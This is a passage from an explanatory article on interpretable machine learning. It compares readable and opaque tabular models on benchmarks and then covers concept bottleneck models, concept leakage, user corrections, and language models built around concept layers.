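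The amount of data matters too, because in the bound above, doubling the number of cases cancels a doubling of the variance. A lender with ten million noisy records may therefore support a much more complex model than a hospital with 500. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence for the link between noise and large sets is experimental. Their classification results also count every mistake equally, whereas some other loss functions penalise confident mistakes so heavily that a single outlier could determine which models belong to the set.

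The argument also doesn't imply that simple models exist for images or text, where there is little noise of this kind, but readable image models are still possible. According to INFORMS, Rudin's team studied an opaque model that predicts breast cancer risk from mammograms and found that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breast. The team then built a much simpler model around that comparison, and it performed nearly as well. As with Breiman's hepatitis patients, researchers found the readable model by examining an opaque one.

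### Choosing among equally accurate models

When many models are equally accurate, users can choose among them on other grounds. In her interview with Scallan, Rudin gives the example of searching this group of models, called the Rashomon set, for one that meets a fairness constraint. An analyst can also use the set to learn which features matter by looking for those that every good model needs, since a feature used in one may be unnecessary in another.

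However, good models can disagree about individuals. Suppose that 90 per cent of the distinct sets of predictions in a Rashomon set are right about a certain applicant. Two of them picked at random then disagree about her with a probability of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 per cent. Semenova and colleagues call the average of this figure over all cases *pattern diversity*, and prove that it cannot exceed

$$2(\hat L+\theta)(1-\hat L-\theta)+2\theta,$$

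where L̂ is the lowest error in the class. With a margin of one percentage point, the limit is about 13 per cent if the best model is wrong for 5 per cent of cases, and about 45 per cent if it is wrong for 30 per cent.

A bank with noisy data may therefore have the most freedom to choose a readable model, and also the most applicants whose result depends on which model it chooses. In *Model Multiplicity*, Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) consider how such a choice can be justified. A refused applicant can reasonably ask why the bank did not use an equally accurate model that would have given her a better result, and the bank cannot cite accuracy as the reason.

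### What a small gap in AUC means

Many comparisons of readable and opaque models report AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The two kinds of model often differ by only 0.01 or 0.02.

For a model that predicts loan defaults, AUC is the share of pairs of one defaulter and one good borrower in which the model ranks the defaulter as riskier. If 1,000 of 10,000 applicants would default, there are nine million such pairs, and an extra 0.01 of AUC puts 90,000 more of them in the right order. On average, each defaulter ranks as riskier than 90 more of the 9,000 good borrowers.

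The effect on decisions depends on the cut-off. Suppose the bank refuses the 2,000 riskiest applicants, and the scores of defaulters and good borrowers follow two bell curves of the same width. With an AUC of 0.80, the bank refuses about 575 of the 1,000 defaulters. With 0.81 it refuses about 592, and with 0.82 about 609. If the readable model's AUC is 0.01 lower, the bank approves about 17 more defaulters and refuses about 17 more good borrowers. If it is 0.02 lower, the bank makes about 34 more of each error. If a default costs $5,000, the larger gap adds about $170,000 in losses. A bank might accept that for a model it can explain and correct, but a hospital might not accept failing to identify 34 more patients who will die.

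Small accuracy gaps between models are hard to measure on one data set. With 10,000 test cases, an AUC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.009 under a standard formula. Testing both models on the same cases makes the comparison more precise, because an unusual sample tends to affect both scores. Even then, a difference of 0.01 may be due to chance. This is one reason researchers compare models across many data sets.

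### Studies that find little or no loss

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by Hand, from more than 15 years earlier, in which simple models often had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones. If predictive power means improvement over making the same guess for every case, then where a complex model cuts the error from 20 to 10 per cent, a simple one would cut it to 11 per cent or less.

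Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular data sets. They tuned every model extensively, carrying out 68,500 runs in all, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability. This means that readable models are not always less accurate, though they could still be slightly less accurate on average.

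INSEAD's *Does Making AI More Accurate Make It Harder to Understand?* describes a study of nearly 100 classification data sets from areas such as pricing, medical diagnosis and bankruptcy. The researchers used a strict standard of readability, arguing that people can only comprehend models with up to about seven rules. On almost 70 per cent of the data sets, a readable model could replace an opaque one without any loss of accuracy. This means the readable model was less accurate on roughly 30 data sets, but the article does not give the size of the loss.

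*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared readable models with one another on 216 real data sets from the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark, a public collection. It tested nine methods for predicting quantities and seven for yes-or-no outcomes, with some methods in both groups. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula that fits the data, did best at predicting quantities. Characteristics of a data set, such as how close its relationships were to straight lines, helped to predict which method would do best.

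For yes-or-no outcomes, Billa and colleagues found no stable ranking, and the same characteristics gave no useful guidance, so someone who wants a readable classifier should try several. That can take a while, because methods that search for especially compact models took significantly longer to train, which the paper calls an "interpretability tax". The study included no opaque models, so its results do not show how much accuracy readable models lose. Its list of readable methods includes nearest neighbours, which works like the bank's rule about ten similar borrowers.

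### TabArena's less favourable results

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with a public leaderboard, provides the clearest evidence of a gap. It compares 16 models, including the EBM, on 51 data sets that represent real prediction tasks, selected from 1,053. Each data set has between 500 and 250,000 training cases, and the comparison involved training about 25 million versions of the models.

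The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, as chess does. A lead of 400 points means a model should win ten comparisons for every one it loses. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000. "Tuned and ensembled" means the researchers tried up to 200 other settings for a model and combined the predictions of the best versions.

| Model | Elo, default settings | Elo, tuned and ensembled | Average error reduction still possible |
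|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1,246 | 1,569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,206 | 1,532 | 8.3% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,432 | 1,489 | 7.6% |
| EBM | 1,202 | 1,292 | 14.4% |
| Random forest | 1,000 | 1,201 | 14.9% |

After tuning, the EBM rates above the random forest, so replacing a forest with an EBM would lose no accuracy on this benchmark. But the EBM is 277 points behind RealMLP, which should beat it in about 83 per cent of comparisons, and 240 behind LightGBM, which should beat it in about 80 per cent.

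Ratings show how often a model wins but not by how much. The last column shows how much lower the best model's error is on each data set, averaged over all 51, for the tuned and ensembled versions. For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is 1 minus the AUC. If these averages applied to a single data set where the EBM had an AUC of 0.80, LightGBM would have about 0.813, RealMLP about 0.817 and the best model about 0.829. In the bank's case, choosing the EBM over LightGBM or RealMLP would mean between 20 and 30 more bad loans per 10,000 applicants. These figures are rough because the averages also cover tasks with other error measures.

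Some of the benchmark's authors developed RealMLP or other competing models. However, they took the EBM's range of settings from its developers, and the EBM gained a little from training runs that continued past the one-hour limit. The tuned and ensembled EBM was also much faster to use, taking 0.2 seconds to make 1,000 predictions, against about 10 seconds for RealMLP.

An additive model can lose far more accuracy when the outcome depends on three or more inputs together. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) makes this point about data with many high-order interactions, but adds that additive models stay competitive on tabular data, particularly small data sets. In an extreme case, suppose a machine fails whenever an odd number of its three valves are open, and every combination of valve states is equally common. The states of any one or two valves don't help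 predict failure, so an EBM with pair terms does no better than chance. A decision tree with eight leaves would get every case right and still be readable.

### Pretrained tabular models

The newest rivals to EBMs are *tabular foundation models*, neural networks trained in advance on a huge number of tables. The best-known is TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs. Its developers trained it on artificial tables so that it would learn to find patterns in unfamiliar ones. A hospital gives TabPFN its table of past patients together with a new patient's data, and the network produces a prediction in a single pass, without the usual step of fitting the model to the hospital's records.

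Erickson and colleagues tested TabPFNv2 on only 33 of their 51 data sets because it was limited to 10,000 training cases. The tuned and ensembled version came first on 11 of them, more than any other entry, while the tuned and ensembled EBM came first on one. On the full leaderboard, TabPFNv2 was rated 1,414 and the EBM 1,292, even though TabPFNv2 was given the default forest's score on every data set it could not handle.

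Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a version of TabPFN that can handle a million rows with up to 200 features. On TabArena, it beat tuned and ensembled versions of the boosted-tree methods CatBoost, LightGBM and XGBoost in more than 80 per cent of comparisons. A version that uses more computation on each problem won more than 93 per cent. TabPFN-3 also ranked first across 274 data sets on TALENT, a separate benchmark. Boosted-tree methods usually beat the EBM, so if Elo ratings are comparable across the two sets of results, TabPFN-3 should beat a tuned EBM roughly nine times out of ten.

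The accuracy gap varies greatly between data sets in *Robust Tabular Foundation Models* (2025). On a breast cancer data set, logistic regression, the readable model, had an AUC of 0.852. This was 0.033 below a basic TabPFN model (0.885) but above two boosted-tree methods, CatBoost (0.830) and XGBoost (0.773). All four models scored 1.000 on a wine data set. On another medical data set, logistic regression scored 1.000 and the basic TabPFN model scored 0.952.

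One part of TabPFN-3 looks easy to understand. To classify a new patient, its last stage takes a weighted average of past patients' outcomes, giving more weight to those the network represents as similar:

$$p=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\alpha_n^{(h)}y_n,$$

where y_n is the outcome of past patient n, α_n is that patient's weight, and the H parts of this stage each calculate their own set of weights. A doctor could list the past patients who counted most. But the weights come from a network with 53 million parameters, and she could not work out why it treated those patients as similar. As with the bank's rule about similar borrowers, she would also have no term to adjust. Prior Labs also made SHAP values up to 120 times faster to compute, which makes post-hoc explanation cheaper without making the model itself readable.

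### Why the comparisons disagree

With default settings, the EBM and LightGBM are only four Elo points apart, so a small hospital that uses those settings might see no difference between them. CatBoost, however, would still be 230 points ahead of the EBM without tuning. Tuning and ensembling widen the gap between the EBM and LightGBM, adding 326 points to LightGBM but only 90 to the EBM.

Averaging the predicted probabilities of several EBMs produces a model that is no longer a single sum of curves, so it may not count as readable. The EBM's rating with tuning but no ensembling was 1,236, which is closer to what a hospital could expect from a model that its doctors can read. Erickson and colleagues also found that testing settings on one held-out portion of the data, as many earlier benchmarks did, underestimates every model's performance and favours models that already average many fits.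 This could have made EBMs and forests look better relative to other models in older studies.

Results also depend on which readable model researchers choose. *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) describes a trade-off for lenders, but it compares tree ensembles with logistic regression. An EBM can capture curves and pairwise effects that a plain logistic regression misses, so using one may close some of the gap. Rudin's group, in contrast, compares opaque models with scorecards that it has carefully optimised.

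Feature engineering, or creating useful new inputs from the original ones, can help a readable model catch up. Suppose the risk of default depends on an applicant's loan payments plus rent, divided by income. An EBM cannot represent this exactly from the three separate inputs, but it needs only one curve if the bank adds the ratio as a column. TabArena used the features in each data set as they were, and Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that feature engineering could change the ranking. Benchmarks that use fixed data sets also don't measure any gain from correcting the data, as Rudin's team did for the New York electricity grid.

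The choice of data sets matters just as much. Erickson and colleagues rejected most of those they examined, for reasons such as duplication, small size or the lack of a real prediction task. Of the 300 data sets in one earlier benchmark, only 39 met their criteria. They also found data sets that had the same name in different benchmarks but differed in their features or even their outcomes. Simple models will probably do better against flexible ones in a collection with many small, noisy data sets than in one with large data sets. On the 15 TabArena data sets with between 10,000 and 100,000 cases, the strongest version of TabPFN-3 beat tuned LightGBM in over 99 per cent of comparisons.

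The same gap can look large or small depending on the error measure. When the bank's AUC rises from 0.80 to 0.82, the error that TabArena uses falls by a tenth, from 0.20 to 0.18, but the share of correct decisions rises by only 0.7 percentage points, from 81.5 to 82.2 per cent. That share is a poor guide because a bank that lent to everybody would be correct 90 per cent of the time. Elo ratings can make a small gap look large, since a win by 0.001 counts as much as a win by 0.1.

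### Performance when the inputs change

Most of these benchmarks test models on cases that resemble the training data. Readable models might have an advantage when the inputs change, if they rely on more meaningful features. *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer, 2025) tested this with neural networks that predict the emotions in a piece of music. One network first estimated seven musical properties, such as melodiousness and dissonance, and then calculated the emotions from those properties alone. The others predicted the emotions directly from the sound.

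The researchers made tiny changes to the audio, chosen to cause the largest possible errors. The network with named properties was substantially more robust than the ordinary ones. It did about as well as networks specially trained to resist such changes and needed less computation. The researchers also tested a network with the same structure but no training on the named properties, to check that the structure alone did not explain the result.

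The readable network's greater robustness might still come from its extra training data. It learned its musical properties from 5,000 labelled clips, whereas the ordinary networks learned only from 360 film-music excerpts. An opaque network trained on those clips as well might also have become more robust. The experiment also tested deliberately harmful changes to audio, which are unlike the gradual changes in patients or borrowers that affect tabular models.

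Prior Labs' tests include four large data sets in which models learn from earlier records and predict later ones. TabPFN-3 outperformed boosted trees on these data sets even when the trees had been tuned for eight hours, which is some evidence that an opaque model can cope well with change over time. But the comparison did not include an EBM, and no benchmark score accounts for the option of removing outdated terms by hand, as the intensive care doctors did with the blood-clotting test.

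## Concept bottlenecks: predicting through named properties

Scorecards, curves and small trees work best when the inputs already mean something to a person, as age and debt do. A model receives an X-ray as thousands of pixel values, and a radiologist would learn nothing from a curve for the brightness of one pixel. A *concept bottleneck* works around this problem. An opaque network first estimates a short list of *concepts*, human-recognisable properties such as "bone spur" or "black wings", and the model then makes its final prediction from that list alone. The more robust of the music networks that Hoedt and colleagues tested had a concept bottleneck.

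In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived this older idea and showed how to apply it to almost any neural network. They resize one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and train each unit to match that concept's label. A network g turns the image x into concept scores, and a smaller model f turns those scores into a prediction, f(g(x)). If f is a weighted sum, a user can read how much each concept counts toward the prediction. But g remains a black box, so a user who sees that "bone spur" raised the predicted severity still can't see how g found a bone spur in the pixels.

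### Two losses and three ways to train

Each training example needs a label for every concept as well as the correct answer. In *joint* training, the builder fits g and f together by minimising

$$\sum_i\Bigl[L_Y\bigl(f(g(x_i)),y_i\bigr)+\lambda\sum_j L_C\bigl(g_j(x_i),c_{ij}\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The first loss, L_Y, measures the error in predicting the answer y_i. The second, L_C, measures the error in the score for concept j, whose true value is c_ij. The builder chooses λ, and a larger value puts more weight on accurate concepts relative to accurate answers.

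*Sequential* training fits g to the concept labels first, then fits f to the scores that g produces. *Independent* training fits g in the same way but fits f to the true concept values, so f receives g's imperfect scores only once the model is in use. This choice strongly affects whether users can later correct the model.

### The first results on birds and knees

Koh and colleagues tried all three methods on two tasks. In one, models graded arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists had scored. In the other, models identified 200 species in 11,788 bird photographs, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape.

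| Model | Birds: share of species wrong | Knees: typical error in grade (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Ordinary network that also learns the concepts | 16.2% | 0.425 |

The network in the last row is the fairest comparison, because it learned from the same concept labels but did not have to predict through them. The best bottleneck model's error was 3.7 percentage points higher than this network's on birds and no higher on knees. The knee models' advantage over the ordinary network probably came mostly from the extra labels.

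The bottleneck helped more when the researchers pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, giving each species one kind of background in training and a different kind in the test. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 62.7 per cent of test images, compared with 48.2 per cent for the joint bottleneck.

The researchers also simulated a person correcting the concept scores by replacing them with true values from the data set. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. For birds, a large improvement required correcting several groups of concepts, partly because the simulation chose the groups in random order. Corrections helped the independent and sequential bird models but not the joint one, which was the most accurate of the three before any corrections.

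Koh and colleagues acknowledge that these results are optimistic because the simulated person never makes a mistake. The bird labels also make corrections unusually informative. To remove noise, the researchers used majority vote to give every photograph of a species the same concept values, so someone who supplies all 112 values has in effect named the species.

### One correction, worked through

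Suppose a model has to decide whether a photograph shows an American goldfinch, which has black wings and a conical beak, or a yellow warbler, which has neither. Its last layer calculates the goldfinch's lead over the warbler as

$$\text{lead}=4b+3k-3,$$

where b is the score for black wings and k the score for a conical beak, both between 0 and 1. The probability of a goldfinch is 1/(1 + e^(−lead)).

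The photograph shows a goldfinch in shade, and the network gives it 0.1 for black wings and 0.7 for a conical beak. Goldfinch's lead is −0.5 and its probability is 38 per cent, so the model predicts "warbler". A birdwatcher who can make out the wings changes the 0.1 to 1. The lead rises by 4 × 0.9 = 3.6, to 3.1, and the probability rises to 96 per cent. She can work this out before making the correction, and she doesn't need to know the species. The correction affects only this photograph. To change how the model scores every bird, she would have to edit the weight of 4, as the doctor edited the asthma term.

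The calculation is less simple when f takes raw scores with no upper limit, as it did in the joint bird model, because no raw score means "certainly true". Koh and colleagues therefore set a true concept to the 95th percentile of its scores in the training data and a false one to the 5th. When they connected f to probabilities instead, corrections worked better, but the error without corrections rose from 19.9 to 22.4 per cent.

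### How concept scores leak

A concept score can carry information unrelated to the concept's name. Researchers call this *leakage*. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a model that has to tell cats from dogs using only the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true concept values cannot separate them.

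The decimals in the concept scores can distinguish cats from dogs, however. Suppose joint training produces a network that gives cats 0.98 for fur and 0.94 for tail, and gives dogs 0.94 for fur and 0.98 for tail. Every score rounds to 1, so the concepts look perfectly accurate. If the last layer calculates 100 × (fur − tail), it gets +4 for every cat and −4 for every dog, and classifies each one correctly with 98 per cent confidence.

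Joint training favors this arrangement. With the usual logarithmic loss, the slightly lowered concept scores add about 0.08 per animal to the concept loss, while the loss on the answer falls from 0.69 (a coin toss) to 0.02. If λ is 0.01, as in the joint bird model, the concept scores add less than 0.001 to the total loss.

Suppose a user confirms that a dog has fur and changes the fur score from 0.94 to 1. The last layer then calculates 100 × (1 − 0.98) = +2, and the model predicts "cat" with 88 per cent confidence. The user's correction is true, but it has made the prediction wrong. If she also sets the tail score to 1, the model gives "cat" and "dog" 50 per cent each.

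### Evidence of leakage in trained models

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage by training knee models with only one concept each. Models that received the concept's true value had errors of between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models, which estimated the same concept from the X-ray, had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50. A score that conveyed only the concept could not have predicted the grade better than the concept's true value did, so the joint models' scores must have carried other information about the grade.

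Margeloiu and colleagues also made saliency maps for the bird models and found that the prediction of "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird, even with independent training. This evidence is weaker because saliency maps can mislead, and the researchers suspect that the maps are poorly suited to this purpose.

Training the concept network separately does not prevent leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, used handwritten digits and two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always false, and trained the concept network on the concepts alone. A second network then used the two scores to predict whether a digit was odd or even. It was right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The score for "is a 4" reflects how far an image is from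 looking like a 4, and this distance varies between digits.

One remedy is to pass only yes-or-no values to f, which makes the concepts "hard" instead of "soft". In Havasi and colleagues' comparison on the bird photographs, a soft joint model identified the species correctly in 82.1 per cent of photographs but got all 112 concepts right in only 0.1 per cent. This is a strict measure, since a model that was right about each concept 97 per cent of the time, independently, would get them all right in only 3 per cent of photographs. An ordinary hard model still got them all right in 68.0 per cent, and identified the species correctly in 79.5 per cent.

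They then improved the hard model by predicting the concepts one after another, each using those before it, so that the model could learn that some combinations never occur. This version got 81.7 per cent of species right and all the concepts right in 81.4 per cent of photographs. It also improved when the researchers corrected its concepts, while the soft sequential and joint models got worse. So when the concepts cover everything relevant, a model can avoid most leakage and lose at most about one point of accuracy. By the researchers' figures, the improved version took about five times as long to train. Hard concepts don't prevent all leakage, though, since Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can also carry a lot of information about an image.

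### Measuring and reducing leakage

Information theory gives a definition of leakage. The mutual information I(A;B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. A score Ĉ_j leaks information about the answer Y if

$$I(\hat C_j;Y)>I(C_j;Y),$$

where C_j is the concept's true value. The difficulty is estimating the left-hand side from data. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, do it by training classifiers on the concept scores. Their measure detected the expected trends in synthetic data, but its stability depended on the type of classifier, and they leave real data sets largely to future work.

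*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a simpler test, which shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that they no longer describe their images, and retrains the model. On a set of photographs in ten classes, a model that relies on what its concepts mean should then be right 10 per cent of the time, and any higher accuracy is leakage. The paper's own model passed, while an earlier one that feeds continuous scores to its last layer leaked strongly.

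*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage follows from the training objective. The concept loss requires each score to contain everything about its concept, but nothing prevents the score from containing other information too. The paper adds a third loss that pulls the score towards one fixed value when the concept is present, such as +3, and another when it is absent, such as −3. Any systematic difference between the "fur" scores of furry cats and furry dogs then adds to the loss. The fixed values also give users a number to enter when they correct a score.

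### When the list of concepts is incomplete

Preventing leakage can make a model much less accurate if its concepts leave out something relevant. Mahinpei and colleagues built an artificial task whose answer depends on three independent properties, and labelled only two of them. A network given the true values of those two had an AUC of 0.875. A joint bottleneck with the same two concepts reached 0.999 because its concept scores also leaked information about the third.

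The loss can be much larger with real images. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports a test that kept only 22 of the 112 bird concepts. An independently trained bottleneck, which hardly leaks, identified the species correctly 47.6 per cent of the time. A model with 500 extra units alongside the concepts did so 73.3 per cent of the time. These units form a *residual*, the part of a model's internal state that bypasses the concepts and has no human label.

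A builder with an incomplete list must therefore choose between a less accurate model and one that predicts partly through a channel nobody can read. Koh and colleagues warned that such a channel might duplicate the concepts, so a user could no longer change one in isolation. The channel also does not reliably capture the missing information. When Mahinpei and colleagues added one spare unit for their third property, the unit did not consistently represent that property and sometimes carried information about the other two.

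Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a residual can be harmless if it holds only what the concepts lack. To encourage this, the builder adds a loss that measures how well the model predicts after true values have replaced all the concept scores. Relying on those true values is then the easiest way for f to do well, which leaves the residual to supply the rest. Without this loss, correcting concepts in the model with 500 extra units did almost nothing. With it, corrections worked well and accuracy did not suffer. (Havasi and colleagues had kept a residual compatible with corrections by similar means, training f on the true concepts together with the unlabelled ones.)

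Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species with those of the independent bottleneck. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, compared with 4.5 for two independent bottlenecks trained from different random starts. This suggests that the model uses its named concepts in much the same way as the independent bottleneck. But the 500 unlabelled units can still have a large combined influence, and they account for most of a gain of almost 26 percentage points.

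Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete list of concepts gives only a partial explanation with or without leakage, so users might as well have the more accurate model. A list of 22 concepts cannot fully explain why a bird belongs to its species, but it can fully explain the last step of a hard bottleneck without a residual, including its mistakes, because the model calculates its answer from those concepts alone. A regulator who wants to know why a system refused someone may care about this more than about accuracy, though a birdwatcher probably would not.

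Builders can test how much a model depends on its residual. Havasi and colleagues estimate how much of the available information about the answer is in the named concepts, and their model can also predict without the residual. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) proposes a test that replaces the concept values with random ones. If the concepts are sufficient for the task and the residual does not duplicate them, accuracy should fall almost to chance.

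### What a residual does to a correction

Return to the shaded goldfinch, and suppose the model has a residual that makes its own estimate, r, of whether the wings are black. Joint training has given r most of the weight that used to belong to the concept:

$$\text{lead}=0.4b+3.6r+3k-3.$$

With b and r both at 0.1, the lead is −0.5, as before. When the birdwatcher changes b to 1, the lead rises by only 0.36, to −0.14. The model still predicts "warbler", even though the screen now shows black wings. She cannot correct r, because nobody knows that this part of the residual concerns wings.

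Correcting a concept score can also make the prediction worse. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that this can happen even when a model comes arbitrarily close to meeting Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions. During training, f may learn to use the residual to compensate for typical errors in the concept scores. Correcting a score while the residual stays fixed then gives f a combination of scores and residual that it has not learned to handle.

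One study tested bird models with 50 concepts and a residual, correcting the concepts in 512 random orders. When the models were trained with Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, correcting all 50 concepts improved predictions on average. But in 91.2 per cent of the orders, the model at some point did worse on average than with no corrections. This matters because few users would check all 50 concepts. Adding a training penalty for any single correction that makes the prediction worse reduced the share to 51.4 per cent, while accuracy stayed at about 78 per cent. However, these percentages count even tiny setbacks. The worst rise in loss during the corrections averaged only 0.0054 without the penalty and 0.0004 with it.

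Another approach is to let a correction change the residual too. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, have the network estimate how each concept score varies with each residual unit. When a user changes one concept score by Δc, the expected value of a residual unit changes by

$$\Delta r=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(r,c)}{\operatorname{var}(c)}\,\Delta c.$$

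If the covariance is 0.6 and the variance 1, raising the raw score for black wings by 4 raises the residual unit by 2.4. Marcou and colleagues report that their model is more accurate than competing models on tasks with incomplete concepts, and that corrections remain effective. But the network estimates the covariances separately for each image, so although the correction works better, the birdwatcher can no longer work out its effect from a few fixed weights.

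### What corrections require of people

Even accurate corrections to a model's concept scores can turn right predictions into wrong ones. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), researchers raised the score of every concept that the labels marked as present in a bird photograph. Accuracy rose from 76.5 to 83.2 per cent. The edits fixed 61 per cent of the errors but made 10 per cent of the right predictions wrong, so the model lost roughly one correct answer for every two it gained.

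People can check only a few concepts, so the order matters. A natural rule is to start with the concept whose answer would move the prediction most on average. For the original goldfinch model, the scores imply a 10 per cent chance that checking the wings raises the lead by 3.6 and a 90 per cent chance that it lowers the lead by 0.4, an average movement of 0.72. The same calculation gives 1.26 for the beak. Someone following this rule would therefore check the beak first, although the serious mistake is about the wings. Confirming the beak would raise the goldfinch's probability to only 60 per cent. Rules like this are least useful when the network is confidently wrong. For the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues instead used a fixed order that they had worked out on separate data.

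*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) compares several such rules and includes the cost of asking. According to the paper, an expert's time will usually cost far more than running the network, so it makes sense to use extra computation to choose better questions. Reusing old answers can also save time. The system in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) stores each correction and applies it to new images that resemble the corrected one, though a mistaken correction could spread in the same way.

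Mistakes do more damage in models that are easier to control. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that models which gained more from correct interventions also lost more from incorrect ones. In the goldfinch example, wrongly changing the wing score from 0.1 to 1 moves the lead by 3.6 in the model without a residual but by only 0.36 in the model with one. The residual reduces the harm from this mistake, just as it reduces the benefit of a correct change.

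People also intervene for reasons that the simulations leave out. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports that only about half of experts' interventions corrected errors, while the rest adjusted features. The experts intervened less over time, perhaps because they had learned how the model behaved, and they said they gave its predictions little weight. Lay people with an accurate model also mostly adjusted features, apparently to see how it would respond. Experimenting this way can teach a user how a model works, but a test that only replaces wrong values with right ones does not measure that benefit.

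## Language models built around a concept layer

A bird classifier chooses among 200 species, and 112 concepts cover most of what it needs. A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of around 100,000. The right choice may depend on grammar, spelling, tone, or the name of somebody mentioned three pages earlier, and nobody has a list of concepts that covers all of this. A language model that writes through named concepts therefore needs another way to use information the list leaves out. How much users can read or control depends largely on how much of each prediction bypasses the named concepts.

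### Adding concepts to an existing language model

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) converted existing language models into concept bottleneck models. Their first version sorts texts into categories. ChatGPT proposed between 208 and 476 concepts for each task, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews, and a smaller model scored how closely each training text matched each concept. A new layer in the language model learned to reproduce these scores, and the model used a weighted sum of them to choose a category. On four data sets, its accuracy ranged from 0.6 points below that of an ordinary fine-tuned model to 0.3 points above.

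Some of that accuracy may come from leakage. Before training, the researchers set a concept's score to zero whenever the text belonged to a different category from the one ChatGPT had proposed the concept for. A positive review that calls the restaurant overpriced would therefore score zero for "overpriced", which trains that unit to detect negative reviews as well as complaints about price. Setting these scores to zero raised accuracy by about 3.5 points on average. When the researchers removed "overpriced" from the trained model, its predictions for 2,726 reviews changed from negative to positive, but a separate model found a clear complaint about price in only 79 per cent of those reviews.

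Sun and colleagues built a text-generating model by adding a concept layer and a parallel layer of unlabelled units to Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. A model with this structure can learn to ignore the concepts and predict the next token from the unlabelled units alone. To prevent this, the researchers trained a small classifier to guess the concept from the unlabelled units, while training those units to make its guesses useless.

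Sun and colleagues tested control by setting one concept to a high value and the others to zero, then checking whether the resulting text matched the concept. With 14 categories of encyclopedia article, the text matched 76 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent without the extra training. The text was about as fluent as an ordinary model's on encyclopedia topics but less fluent on restaurant reviews, where its perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable the text is to another language model) was 13.0, compared with 6.6 for the ordinary model. Sun and colleagues consider such gaps unimportant because the perplexity of garbled text can reach about 500. The models had only two to 14 concepts, which were the categories in each data set.

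### How Steerling-8B divides a prediction

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* presents Steerling-8B, a model trained from the start with 33,732 named concepts built in. The company Guide Labs released the model in February 2026 and published the full paper in August. The concepts come from Atlas, an automated system that labelled the training text. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) added a concept layer to a model that generates protein sequences.

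Most language models write one token at a time from left to right. Steerling is a *diffusion* language model, which is trained to fill in blanks. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens. Each block starts out entirely blank, and the model first fills the position where its prediction has the highest confidence. Guide Labs chose this design partly because a concept usually spans several words, and partly because a blank is a natural baseline for measuring how much each word of the prompt matters.

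At each position, a large neural network summarises the text as a *hidden state* h, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model multiplies h by a set of weights W_y for each possible token y, which gives that token a score. The higher a token's score is relative to the others, the more probable the token becomes. Steerling first divides the hidden state into three parts:

$$\bar h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon,\qquad \hat k=\sum_i k_iK_i,\qquad \hat u=\sum_j u_jU_j,\qquad \varepsilon=h-\hat k-\hat u.$$

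The first part, k̂, comes from the known concepts. Each k_i is a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly concept i is present, and K_i is the concept's *direction*, a list of 4,096 numbers that the model has learned for it. The second part, û, works the same way for 101,196 unknown concepts, which the model forms during training without labels. The residual ε is whatever remains. The score then splits into three matching parts:

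$$\text{score}(y)=\underbrace{W_y\cdot\hat k}_{\text{known}}+\underbrace{W_y\cdot\hat u}_{\text{unknown}}+\underbrace{W_y\cdot\varepsilon}_{\text{residual}}.$$

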